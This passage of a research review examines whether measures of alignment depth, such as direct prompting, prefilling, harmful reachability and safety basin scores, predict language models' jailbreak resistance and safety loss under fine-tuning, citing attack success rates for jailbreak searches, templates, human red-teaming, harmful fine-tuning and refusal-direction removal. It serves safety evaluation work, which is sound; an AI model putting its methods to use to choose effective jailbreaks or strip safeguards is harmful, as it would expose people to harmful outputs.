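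Correlations are likely to be lower elsewhere, for several reasons. Of the 33 models, 24 are public models named in the appendix, including six versions of Mistral 7B. The rest are checkpoints from further training of one Llama model, so the number of independent cases is well below 33. The predictors and the outcome also use the same requests and judges. Finally, the models range from some with little safety training to others trained specifically to resist attacks, so they are easier to rank than a group of similar commercial models would be.

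The prefilling test came last, even though the design should have favoured it in particular. Of the 727 attempts, 590 used GCG, AutoDAN, BEAST or AmpleGCG. The first three search for prompts that make an affirmative opening likely, and AmpleGCG was trained on suffixes that GCG had found. The prefilling test supplies the kind of opening these attacks aim for.

The two-stage account of harmful answers may explain this. Prefilling, unlike direct prompting, skips the first stage, in which the model begins to comply, and models may differ more at that stage than at the second. Alternatively, Beyer and colleagues may simply have used a poor prefix. They tried only one kind, and Struppek's survey found that success varies enormously with the kind of prefix.

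### What a depth test adds to a refusal rate

If direct prompting already ranks models at 0.94, a depth test has little left to explain. How much it could add depends on three correlations: r₁ between direct prompting and the outcome, r₂ between the depth test and the outcome, and r₁₂ between the two predictors. The share of variation that both predictors explain together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

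If ranks are treated as scores, direct prompting alone explains 88% (0.94²) of the variation in ranks. That leaves at most 12% for any other predictor to explain, and some of that must be noise. Adding prefilling, which has a correlation of 0.79, would raise the total to 96% if the two predictors correlated with each other at 0.6, to 92% if they correlated at 0.7, and not at all if they correlated at 0.84. Beyer and colleagues compared the predictors one at a time and did not report how they correlate with each other. Their study therefore shows predictive validity but does not test whether one predictor adds to what another already explains (incremental validity).

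Prefilling is still worth measuring as an attack in its own right. But using depth to predict jailbreak resistance in general requires evidence that a depth test predicts it better than a plain refusal rate does, and Beyer's results give little reason to expect a large improvement in ranking.

A few studies have tested incremental validity with other measures. Che and colleagues found that tampering attacks only modestly improved forecasts based on other prompt attacks. Wang and colleagues used capability as the simpler measure, which correlated at 0.60 with how often agents completed their tasks. None of three safety benchmarks detectably improved that forecast. AgentHarm's link with jailbreak resistance remained after adjusting for capability, but AgentHarm has much in common with direct prompting.

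In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied 79 models, a larger and more varied group that included proprietary ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sent the models 2,622 prompts, most taken from the last turn of jailbreak conversations. They turned each model's answers into vectors, placed models with similar answers near one another on a map, and used a new model's position to predict its ASR. For comparison, they estimated the same ASR from a small random sample of the prompts.

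Combining the map with the sample reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points when the sample had five prompts, 2.4 points when it had ten and 0.3 points when it had 50. Information from similar models is therefore useful when the sample is very small, but adds almost nothing at 50 prompts. This is a harder test for the map than a comparison with direct prompting would be for a depth measure, because Helm and colleagues drew the sample from the same prompts that define the outcome.

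Helm and colleagues also found that a map based only on answers to harmless prompts predicted ASR about as well as one based on a typical category of harmful prompts. They take this as a sign that the map captures a general behavioural posture. It may also capture the developer's style or the model's capability. A depth test might therefore correlate with jailbreak resistance partly because of traits that show in any conversation. A convincing study would compare the test with a baseline built from answers to harmless prompts, as well as with direct prompting.

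### Harm that a single answer misses

In direct prompting, Beyer and colleagues looked at one answer per request, the one that results from always taking the most probable token. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, proposed measuring the probability of all the harmful answers that the model could have given. They define the harmful reachability of a request x as

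H_L(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every continuation y of L tokens that a judge labels harmful

Reachability equals the chance that a single answer, sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities and cut off after L tokens, is harmful. A model that refuses when it always picks the most probable token could still have a reachability of 0.2.

Nobody can compute the full sum, because the number of possible continuations multiplies by the size of the vocabulary with every token. Kapoor and colleagues therefore estimate it with a smaller tree of continuations:

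1. Starting from the request, rank the possible next tokens by probability.
2. Keep the most probable ones until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two.
3. Repeat for each branch until it is eight tokens long, which gives at most 2⁸, or 256, continuations.
4. Have a judge model label each continuation, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

The estimate treats the probability of the discarded branches as unknown, so it is a lower limit if the judge's labels are right. If two tokens cover at least 99% of the probability at every step, the tree retains at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the total. If they cover only 80%, it retains 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

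Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to four models using 100 harmful requests, first unchanged and then inserted into 18 jailbreak templates. For the templates, they took the highest reachability among the 18.

| Model | ASR, direct prompting (%) | Reachability, direct prompting | ASR, any of 18 templates (%) | Reachability, worst of 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.002 | 76.7 | 0.144 |
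| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0.004 | 100.0 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.004 | 100.0 | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0.211 | 100.0 | 0.782 |

All four models tie at zero under direct prompting, but Mistral has about 50 times as much reachable harm on plain requests as either Qwen model. With the templates, it has less than both. A forecast based on reachable harm on plain requests would therefore have ranked Mistral last under the templates, where it was second best. The forecast would have correctly predicted that Llama is safest.

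The size of the reversal is uncertain because the tree can miss different amounts of probability in different models. If Mistral spreads its probability over more tokens than Qwen does, the tree misses more of Mistral's probability, and Mistral's score under the templates is too low. Knowing the retained probability for each model would help to resolve this uncertainty.

The eight-token horizon also limits what we can learn about depth from reachability. Eight tokens seldom contain much harmful detail, so the judge's label probably depends mainly on whether the model has started to comply. Reachability is therefore almost the opposite of a prefilling score, which measures what the model does after it is given the start of a compliant response. Using both might predict jailbreaks better than using either alone, but nobody appears to have tried this.

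Kapoor and colleagues also checked reachability against actual answers. They combined 30 requests with the 18 templates, sampled 100 answers to each of the 540 resulting prompts and had a different judge score them. The rank correlation between reachability and the share of harmful answers was 0.53 for Llama, 0.61 for Mistral, 0.72 for the smaller Qwen and 0.73 for the larger one. These correlations compare prompts within each model, so they support using reachability to choose which template to try next but do not show that it can rank models. Choosing templates this way raised the ASR to between 2.6 and 7.4 times that of random choice.

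The ranking changed again when the attacker could adapt. TAP is an automated search that develops several rewritten prompts at once. Its ASR was 33.3% against Qwen2.5-7B, 57.0% against Llama and 65.8% against Mistral. Qwen2.5-7B, the larger Qwen model, was now the hardest to break, although it had been one of the two weakest against the templates. The comparison is not quite fair because Qwen2.5-7B also wrote the attacks against itself and may be a weaker attacker than the one used on the other models. But it suggests that a test could correctly predict resistance to templates and still mislead a developer about resistance to search.

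Asking the same question many times is a simpler way to look beyond a single refusal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, the ASR was zero. With 100 answers, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to the stricter of two judging methods. (The other method only looked for refusal phrases and counted every request as broken, even though some of the answers were incoherent.)

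Repeated sampling, averaged over all the answers, estimates much the same quantity as harmful reachability, but it does not restrict the tokens or stop after eight tokens. It could therefore help with the main weakness of direct prompting, which is that it tends to give good models identical scores of zero. Nguyen's study had three models and Kapoor's had four, too few to show whether repeated sampling would improve the ranking.

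### Larger models and human attackers

Nobody appears to have repeated Beyer's comparison on current large reasoning models, and the available evidence suggests that direct prompting would rank them less accurately. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), adding jailbreaks substantially changed the safety rankings. Models in the Llama series looked robust under direct prompting, but jailbreaks raised their ASR at least several-fold and sometimes by orders of magnitude. The ASR of the Claude series stayed low and sometimes fell. *ForesightSafety Bench* attributes the contrast to a "soft" defence that intercepts requests superficially and a "hard" one that holds throughout the answer. This resembles the distinction between shallow and deep alignment, but it is an interpretation of the jailbreak results. It could count as a prediction only if an independent test of depth showed the same contrast.

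Direct prompting and prefilling can also give different results for large models. Among the six models that Struppek and colleagues examined most closely, Kimi-K2-Thinking was one of the best at refusing plain requests, but the most effective kind of prefix succeeded against it more than 90% of the time. A fixed prefilling test, like a fixed set of jailbreaks, can miss a model's weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B resisted most standard prefixes placed at the start of its reasoning, but one that Struppek and colleagues wrote specifically for it succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

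It is also unclear which attacker should set the standard. In Nasr's study, human red-teamers and an automated search both attempted 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The red-teamers broke all of them and the search broke 69%, but that compares the combined efforts of up to several hundred people with one run of the search. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, only the best, who broke 75%, did better than the search. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI reports that its automated red-teamer substantially outperformed human attacks on another set of prompt-injection tasks, but cautions that this does not make it better in general. Beyer's six attacks are much older than this system, so a test that predicts their success well may not predict what a current attacker can do.

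Li and colleagues compared the rankings of four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct under human and automated attack, which is a small sample. RR is the Circuit Breakers model, and CYGNET is a closed model that also works by changing activations. LAT was trained against disturbances to its activations, and DERTA received refusal training that extends further into the answer. CYGNET's figure of zero comes from its developers' own tests.

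| Defence | Automated attacks (%) | Human red-teamers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CYGNET | 0 | 70.4 |
| RR | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 68.3 | 87.9 |

Li and colleagues caution against using automated results as a proxy for human ones, mainly because CYGNET and RR swap ranks. No other ranks change, and the CYGNET figures come from different set-ups. The gaps between models give better reason for caution. RR and LAT were less than two points apart under automated attacks, which is within sampling error, but human red-teamers found LAT far easier to break. Some of this difference may come from the format, since the red-teamers could use several turns and the automated attacks only one.

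DERTA, whose training most resembles the deepening that Qi and colleagues recommend, came last under both kinds of attack. This doesn't show that deeper refusal training fails against human attackers, because the four defences differ in many other ways and Li and colleagues did not report results for the undefended Llama. But a developer who used the depth of refusal training to predict which of these models would best resist human attackers would have chosen the worst one.

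## Predicting how much safety fine-tuning removes

A test of alignment depth could also help predict how much safety a model will lose when someone fine-tunes it. Companies fine-tune models on harmless data to suit their own tasks, while others train them on harmful answers to remove refusals. The prediction must rely on measurements made before fine-tuning, because anyone who already has the fine-tuned model can test its safety directly. Direct prompting is the obvious first candidate because it ranked models well by jailbreak resistance in Beyer's study.

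### Models that tie before fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, made two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on 10,000. Both then had an ASR of zero on HEx-PHI. They fine-tuned these versions and the original on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions and answers, either by updating all the weights or with LoRA. The table gives the ASR, averaged over two runs.

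| Extra safety examples | Before (%) | All weights, 100 examples (%) | All weights, 5,000 examples (%) | LoRA, 100 examples (%) | LoRA, 5,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

The two versions that tied at zero ended up 26 points apart after full fine-tuning on 100 examples. Another set of runs with 100 random Alpaca examples gave 83.0% and 63.4%, so the gap is probably not due to one unusual sample. Under direct prompting, the version with 256 extra examples looked safer than the original before fine-tuning, but it was less safe in every column afterwards. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original model had the highest ASR of the three before full fine-tuning on 100 examples (7.3%) and the lowest afterwards (63.6%).

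The LoRA columns are a better guide to ordinary customisation, because full fine-tuning damaged the Llama models so badly that a company would be unlikely to deploy them. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples cut their MMLU accuracy from 63–69% to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and even 100 examples lowered it by 14 to 16 points. LoRA lowered it by at most about three points.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, found a similar spread among models that had looked equally safe. They trained four copies of Llama-2-7B on different amounts of preference data, after which each had an ASR of 0% or 1%. They then fine-tuned the copies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ASR rose to 53% for the copy trained on 22,500 preference examples, 32% for 32,800, 36% for 45,000 and 15% for 65,600. (Elsewhere the paper gives 47% and 33% for the first copy, so that figure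 is uncertain.)

Such ties can arise because a model that only just prefers refusing and one that strongly prefers it will both refuse every time. A small change in the weights may be enough to make the first model comply. Guo and colleagues measured this preference as a margin, the raw score of the most favoured refusal token minus that of the most favoured compliance token. In the version with 10,000 extra examples, the margin was positive before fine-tuning and negative after it, and they used it to explain why that model failed. The margin can be measured before fine-tuning, so it could also be tested as a way to predict how much safety fine-tuning will remove from models that tie at zero.

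### Harmful fine-tuning leaves little to rank

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to find out how much safety a determined attacker can remove. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had a published defence. Six attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one is an embedding-space attack. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1. They accepted a configuration only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, they could have selected models too damaged to be much use to an attacker. For example, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

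Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks, and their worst cases ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. As with Che's adversarial fine-tuning, that leaves little variation to predict. The search for the best configuration probably narrows the range further, since an attacker can offset some of the differences between models by adjusting the training to each one. Larger models did no better in a preliminary test, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning with LoRA and its 8B counterpart scored 0.83.

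The embedding-space attack was comparatively mild on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Models may therefore be easier to rank under this attack than under harmful fine-tuning, but the two rankings may differ.

StrongREJECT grades the quality of a harmful answer as well as whether the model refused, so some of the remaining variation comes from answer quality. Qwen3 models that had gone through post-training (the instruction and safety training after pretraining) usually scored lower after the attacks than their base versions. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base. In the Llama 3 family the order was reversed, clearly at 1 billion parameters and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. The post-trained Qwen models refused more often and also wrote poorer harmful answers, while the post-trained Llama models refused about as often as their base versions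 but wrote better ones. The Llama result therefore mostly reflects competence and is not evidence that post-training makes safety shallower.

Forecasts also depend on the choice of benchmark. Across TamperBench's attacks, increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated at 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54 with increases on three other safety benchmarks. A measure that predicts the increase on one benchmark well could easily do worse on another.

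### Defences that hold against weaker attacks

A defence can help under harmless fine-tuning but not under malicious fine-tuning. TamperBench tested CRL, an extension of Circuit Breakers, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After harmless fine-tuning, the model averaged 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it (lower is safer). After malicious attacks, it averaged 0.85 either way. CRL could therefore be useful to a company that fine-tunes on its own customer records, but it would not slow down anyone trying to remove the safeguards.

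TAR lowered the same model's worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. Che and colleagues found the same problem with TAR in their unlearning experiment.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. No defence withstood the full set of attacks without a large loss of capability. They also tried a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and adjusted two defences to resist it. With a defence called Booster, the adjustment lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but the base version of Llama-3-8B improved only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, all these defended models scored at least 0.82.

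The weaker attack can therefore be used to rank defences that the stronger one cannot separate. But the ranking may be of little use against a stronger attacker, since the stronger attack removed the protection from every model, including the one that scored 0.07. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

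Perin and colleagues proposed a defence, LoX, that requires no further training. Safety training changes each weight matrix from W_base to W_base + ΔW. LoX exaggerates the strongest part of that change:

W = W_base + ΔW + α · Proj_k(ΔW)

Here Proj_k keeps only the part of ΔW that lies along its k strongest directions. With k = 6 and α = 1.25, LoX protected Llama-2-7B against every fine-tuning dataset tested. The comparison method was SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

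| Fine-tuning data | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, LoX (%) | ASR, SafeInstr (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpaca | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Dolly, another set of general instructions | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Examples of an obedient persona | 84.3 | 42.3 | 14 |
| 100 harmful answers | 63 | 9 | 57 |

SafeInstr did at least as well as LoX on everything except the harmful answers, where it hardly helped. It also works only if the defender controls the fine-tuning, so it suits a company that sells fine-tuning as a service better than one that publishes its weights. LoX lowered the model's helpfulness before fine-tuning from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and it shortened some refusals to just "No".

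### A property of the model and the data together

Which model is more fragile can depend on the fine-tuning data, as Qi's runs on Llama and Gemma suggested. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two small models on seven datasets. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

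| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected for resembling harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

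School mathematics was the most damaging of the three plainly harmless data sets for Qwen and the least damaging for Llama. In those three rows, the difference between the models accounts for about 70% of the variation and the difference between the data sets for 7%. The remaining 23% comes from how particular models react to particular data, mixed with noise. Knowing that Llama generally loses less safety would not help a company choose between two sets of training data. It also would not help much with the last four rows, where the two models differ little and Llama is sometimes worse.

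The safety ranking of Guo and colleagues' three Llama models reversed when the fine-tuning data changed. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, the version with 10,000 extra safety examples was the safest and the version with 256 was the least safe. After training on 100 Alpaca examples that one selection method rated least likely to conflict with safety, the ASR was 70.6% for the version with 10,000 extra examples, 66.7% for the original and 61.8% for the version with 256. With examples chosen by a different method for the same purpose, all three models had ASRs between 52% and 55%.

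In Perin and colleagues' results, the effect of adding preference data also reverses depending on the fine-tuning dataset. Increasing the preference data from 22,500 to 65,600 examples cut Llama-2's attack success rate after Alpaca fine-tuning from 69% to 32%, but raised it after fine-tuning on the obedient-persona examples from 69.3% to 84.3%. In Mistral-7B, the additional preference data lowered the rate after Alpaca fine-tuning from 80% to 69%, but raised it after fine-tuning on school mathematics from 12% to 22%.

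Some of these reversals may be noise. When Perin and colleagues fine-tuned the same Mistral model on the same ten persona examples three times, the attack success rate was 68%, 0% and 42%. No measurement taken beforehand could have predicted all three results, because the model and the data were the same each time.

But even with no noise at all, a score for the model alone could not settle the matter. Springer and colleagues approximate the loss of safety from a small change in the weights as

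loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where Δθ is the change in the weights. F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply the model's answers to safety-related prompts respond to a change in each direction. F belongs to the model, so a tester can estimate it in advance. Δθ depends on the data, the learning rate and the length of training.

Suppose two models have only two weights each. Model A is more sensitive to changes in the first weight and model B to changes in the second, so F has 10 and 1 on its diagonal for A, and 1 and 10 for B. Fine-tuning that moves the first weight by one unit removes 5 units of safety from A and 0.5 from B. Moving the second weight by one unit instead reverses these figures. The models are equally sensitive overall, so which one has deeper alignment depends on the fine-tuning data. A single score could at most predict the average amount of safety lost over a specified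 set of fine-tuning jobs. That could still be useful to a company that knows roughly what its customers will train on.

### Similarity between safety data and fine-tuning data

One candidate predictor is how closely the safety training examples resemble the later fine-tuning data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety training is fragile when the two are similar. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B on general instructions mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, choosing those most or least similar to a given fine-tuning dataset. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two examples' activations in a model without safety training. They then fine-tuned each model and recorded the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI.

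| Fine-tuning data | 5,000 similar (%) | 5,000 dissimilar (%) | 1,000 similar (%) | 1,000 dissimilar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 list-style Alpaca examples | 74.3 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| 100 harmful answers | 67.0 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 39.7 | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.0 | 35.7 | 55.0 | 47.7 |

Hsiung and colleagues report that similarity between the safety data and the fine-tuning data raised the share of harmful answers by as much as 10.33 points. In the results without an added defence, however, the average difference is only 2.6 points, and one of the eight comparisons goes the other way. Each difference has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. Using 1,000 safety examples instead of 5,000 had about three times as large an effect, raising the share of harmful answers by about 8 points on average. Prompting the models directly before fine-tuning would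 have given some warning of this, because those with 1,000 examples already answered about 21% of requests harmfully, compared with 7% for those with 5,000.

In Llama-2-13B, the similarity of the safety data seems to have affected how safe the models were before fine-tuning, and to have hardly changed how much safety they lost. The later version of *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports a larger difference for this model, averaging 6.9 points between similar and dissimilar safety data. However, the models trained on similar data were already 5 to 6 points more harmful before fine-tuning, averaged over the four data sets.

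A practical advantage of similarity is that a company with both datasets can compute it before training anything. Outsiders usually can't, because developers seldom publish their safety data. On this evidence similarity is a weak predictor, but it could add a little to a forecast because it varied in the 7B models, while the results of direct prompting hardly did.

In the same experiments, fine-tuning on the list-style examples damaged safety about as much as fine-tuning on harmful answers, even though the lists contained nothing harmful. In an earlier test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning on 100 such examples raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 56%.

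### Curvature

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why harmless fine-tuning damages safety at all. In a model with billions of weights, a few directions might control refusal, and the first updates from an unrelated task should barely touch them. But the path of training curves. If it bends towards the sensitive directions with strength γ, the distance travelled along them, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least

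γt²/2 − εt

early in training, where t is training time and ε is the small overlap at the start. (The full bound also subtracts a term in t³.) The loss of safety depends on the square of this distance. If ε is negligible, the lower limit on the loss grows with the fourth power of time, so that doubling the training multiplies it by 16. This could explain why safety sometimes seems to hold for a while and then fail abruptly.

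The bound gives no information until t exceeds 2ε/γ, and it applies only near the starting weights, so it can't be used to predict how unsafe a model will be at the end of an ordinary fine-tuning run. In principle, someone could estimate γ in advance from the model and the data. Springer and colleagues recommend doing so, but say that calculating the necessary curvature still takes too much compute.

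They tested a simpler overlap score, in effect the formula ΔθᵀFΔθ applied to each part of the model. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for harmful answers and bad advice than for the plainly harmless data, but it did not pick out the Alpaca examples selected for resembling harmful data. With LoRA, it did not clearly follow harmfulness. A larger objection is that the score needs Δθ, which exists only after fine-tuning. By then a tester could give the model the 520 harmful requests and count how many it answers.

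Curvature measured before fine-tuning may even mislead. Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduced the model's sharpest curvature for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers, which makes the aligned model look robust. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the curvature in part of the last layer 11-fold, and the model's refusals collapsed. The same measurement for science questions rose only 1.2-fold, and the model lost far less of its ability to answer them.

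A related measure from Perin and colleagues needs no fine-tuned model. It is the share of the weight change from safety training that lies along its ten strongest directions. For their four Llama-2 copies, in order of increasing preference data, the shares were 0.431, 0.406, 0.471 and 0.387. Their rank correlation with the ASR after fine-tuning on mathematics is 0.8. The amount of preference data, which a developer already knows, predicts the ASR equally well, with a correlation of -0.8. Four copies of one model can't show whether either relation would hold elsewhere. Perin and colleagues emphasise how far the share falls during fine-tuning, which explains the damage rather than predicting it.

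### The safety basin score

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, proposed a score that requires neither fine-tuning data nor a fine-tuned model. It is based on the safety basin, the region around a model's weights in which its safety survives random changes. The score, VISAGE, is the average distance of the ASR below 100% across random changes of different sizes:

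VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(θ + αd)], for α between −0.5 and 0.5

Here θ is the model's weights and d is a random direction, scaled so that α = 0.5 changes each layer by half its size. Suppose a model has an ASR of zero when α is within 0.2 of zero and 90% beyond that. Its score is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10, or 46. If this zero-ASR basin were half as wide, the score would be 28. Both models would have an ASR of zero under direct prompting, so VISAGE could in principle distinguish models that have the same ASR on that test.

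Peng and colleagues ranked four models, from safest to least safe, as Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They report that models with higher scores were safer after fine-tuning. With four models, even a perfect match between two rankings has a two-sided p-value of 0.083. Direct prompting also gives almost the same ranking. On 520 harmful requests, the four models had ASRs of 0.38%, 0.19%, 1.15% and 2.5%, respectively. Only the two Llama models change places, and they differ by a single request. Llama-3 may also rank first partly because of its system prompt. It has no default one, so Peng and colleagues gave it Llama-2's, which they found made every model safer.

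Theory also gives reason for doubt, because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, and a model's basin could be wide in random directions but narrow in the direction in which fine-tuning moves them. If ten directions out of 7 billion controlled refusal, a random change would on average put little more than a billionth of its squared length into them, whereas fine-tuning might move the weights mostly along them.

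Perin and colleagues plotted the ASR of one of their Llama-2 models along the direction that fine-tuning took, and found that the model sat in a narrow valley. LoX moved it to a flatter area, and the same fine-tuning then did much less damage. This supports the idea behind the basin score, that distance from the edge matters. But they could draw the plot only after fine-tuning the model, so it can't predict the damage in advance. Testing whether random directions are a good enough substitute would take many more than four models, preferably ones that score the same under direct prompting.

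### Prefilling as a forecast

There is little evidence that prefilling scores predict how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. Qi's deepened Llama-2 resisted both prefilling attacks and fine-tuning better than the original did, but that result compares only two versions of one model. Forecasting the loss would require prefilling scores for a range of models before fine-tuning and their attack success rates afterwards. Guo, Perin and Peng don't provide these data because they all used direct prompting to compare their models before fine-tuning.

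After fine-tuning the models on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues made them begin each answer with a refusal phrase, the opposite of a harmful prefix. The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. Once the 10,000-example version had begun to refuse, it nearly always continued, so it evidently kept more than the habit of opening with a refusal. If a prefilling test had shown a similar difference before the fine-tuning, it would have distinguished two models that direct prompting could not.

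### Whether different methods break the same thing

Forecasts of how much refusal a model will lose assume that refusal is lost in much the same way each time. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, tested this by removing refusal from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways. They trained one copy of each model to imitate harmful answers, trained another by reinforcement learning with a judge model that rewarded harmful answers, and edited the weights of a third to remove the refusal direction. All the copies then scored close to 5 out of 5 for harmfulness, so their attack success rates, as ordinarily measured, would have been about equal.

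The models differed in how well they could still judge harmful requests. When asked whether a harmful request broke safety policy and whether an assistant should refuse it, the models trained by reinforcement learning answered much as the original models did, even though they complied with the same requests. The models trained by imitation had largely lost this ability. Removing the refusal direction damaged it somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

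The copies also differed in how easily refusal could be restored. When Kabir and Tiganj restored the original model's refusal direction in the activations, they repaired much of the damage caused by removing that direction, some of the damage from reinforcement learning, and almost none of the damage from imitation. A measure based on representations could therefore detect most of the damage from one method but miss much of the damage from another.

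Another of Kabir and Tiganj's tests gave less clear results. They told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering. In Qwen, this lowered the harmfulness score much more for the model trained by reinforcement learning (from 5.0 to 1.0) than for the one trained by imitation (from 4.8 to 4.1). They conclude that imitation leaves models insensitive to such reminders. But in Llama, the score fell slightly more for the model trained by imitation (from 4.9 to 2.5) than for the one trained by reinforcement learning (from 5.0 to 2.7).

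Some of the contrast may come from how heavily Kabir and Tiganj trained each model, because they did not match the learning rates or the number of updates. They also trained each model only once. The imitation-trained Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, so it had lost much more than its safety training. Imitation training with a lower learning rate or fewer updates might have left more of the model's judgement intact.

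Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a small number of safety examples can restore refusal. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 did. If a company damages its model's safety by accident, how easily it can restore refusal may matter more than how much refusal was lost. But someone who removed the safeguards on purpose has no reason to restore them, so for open-weight models the size of the loss is still what matters.
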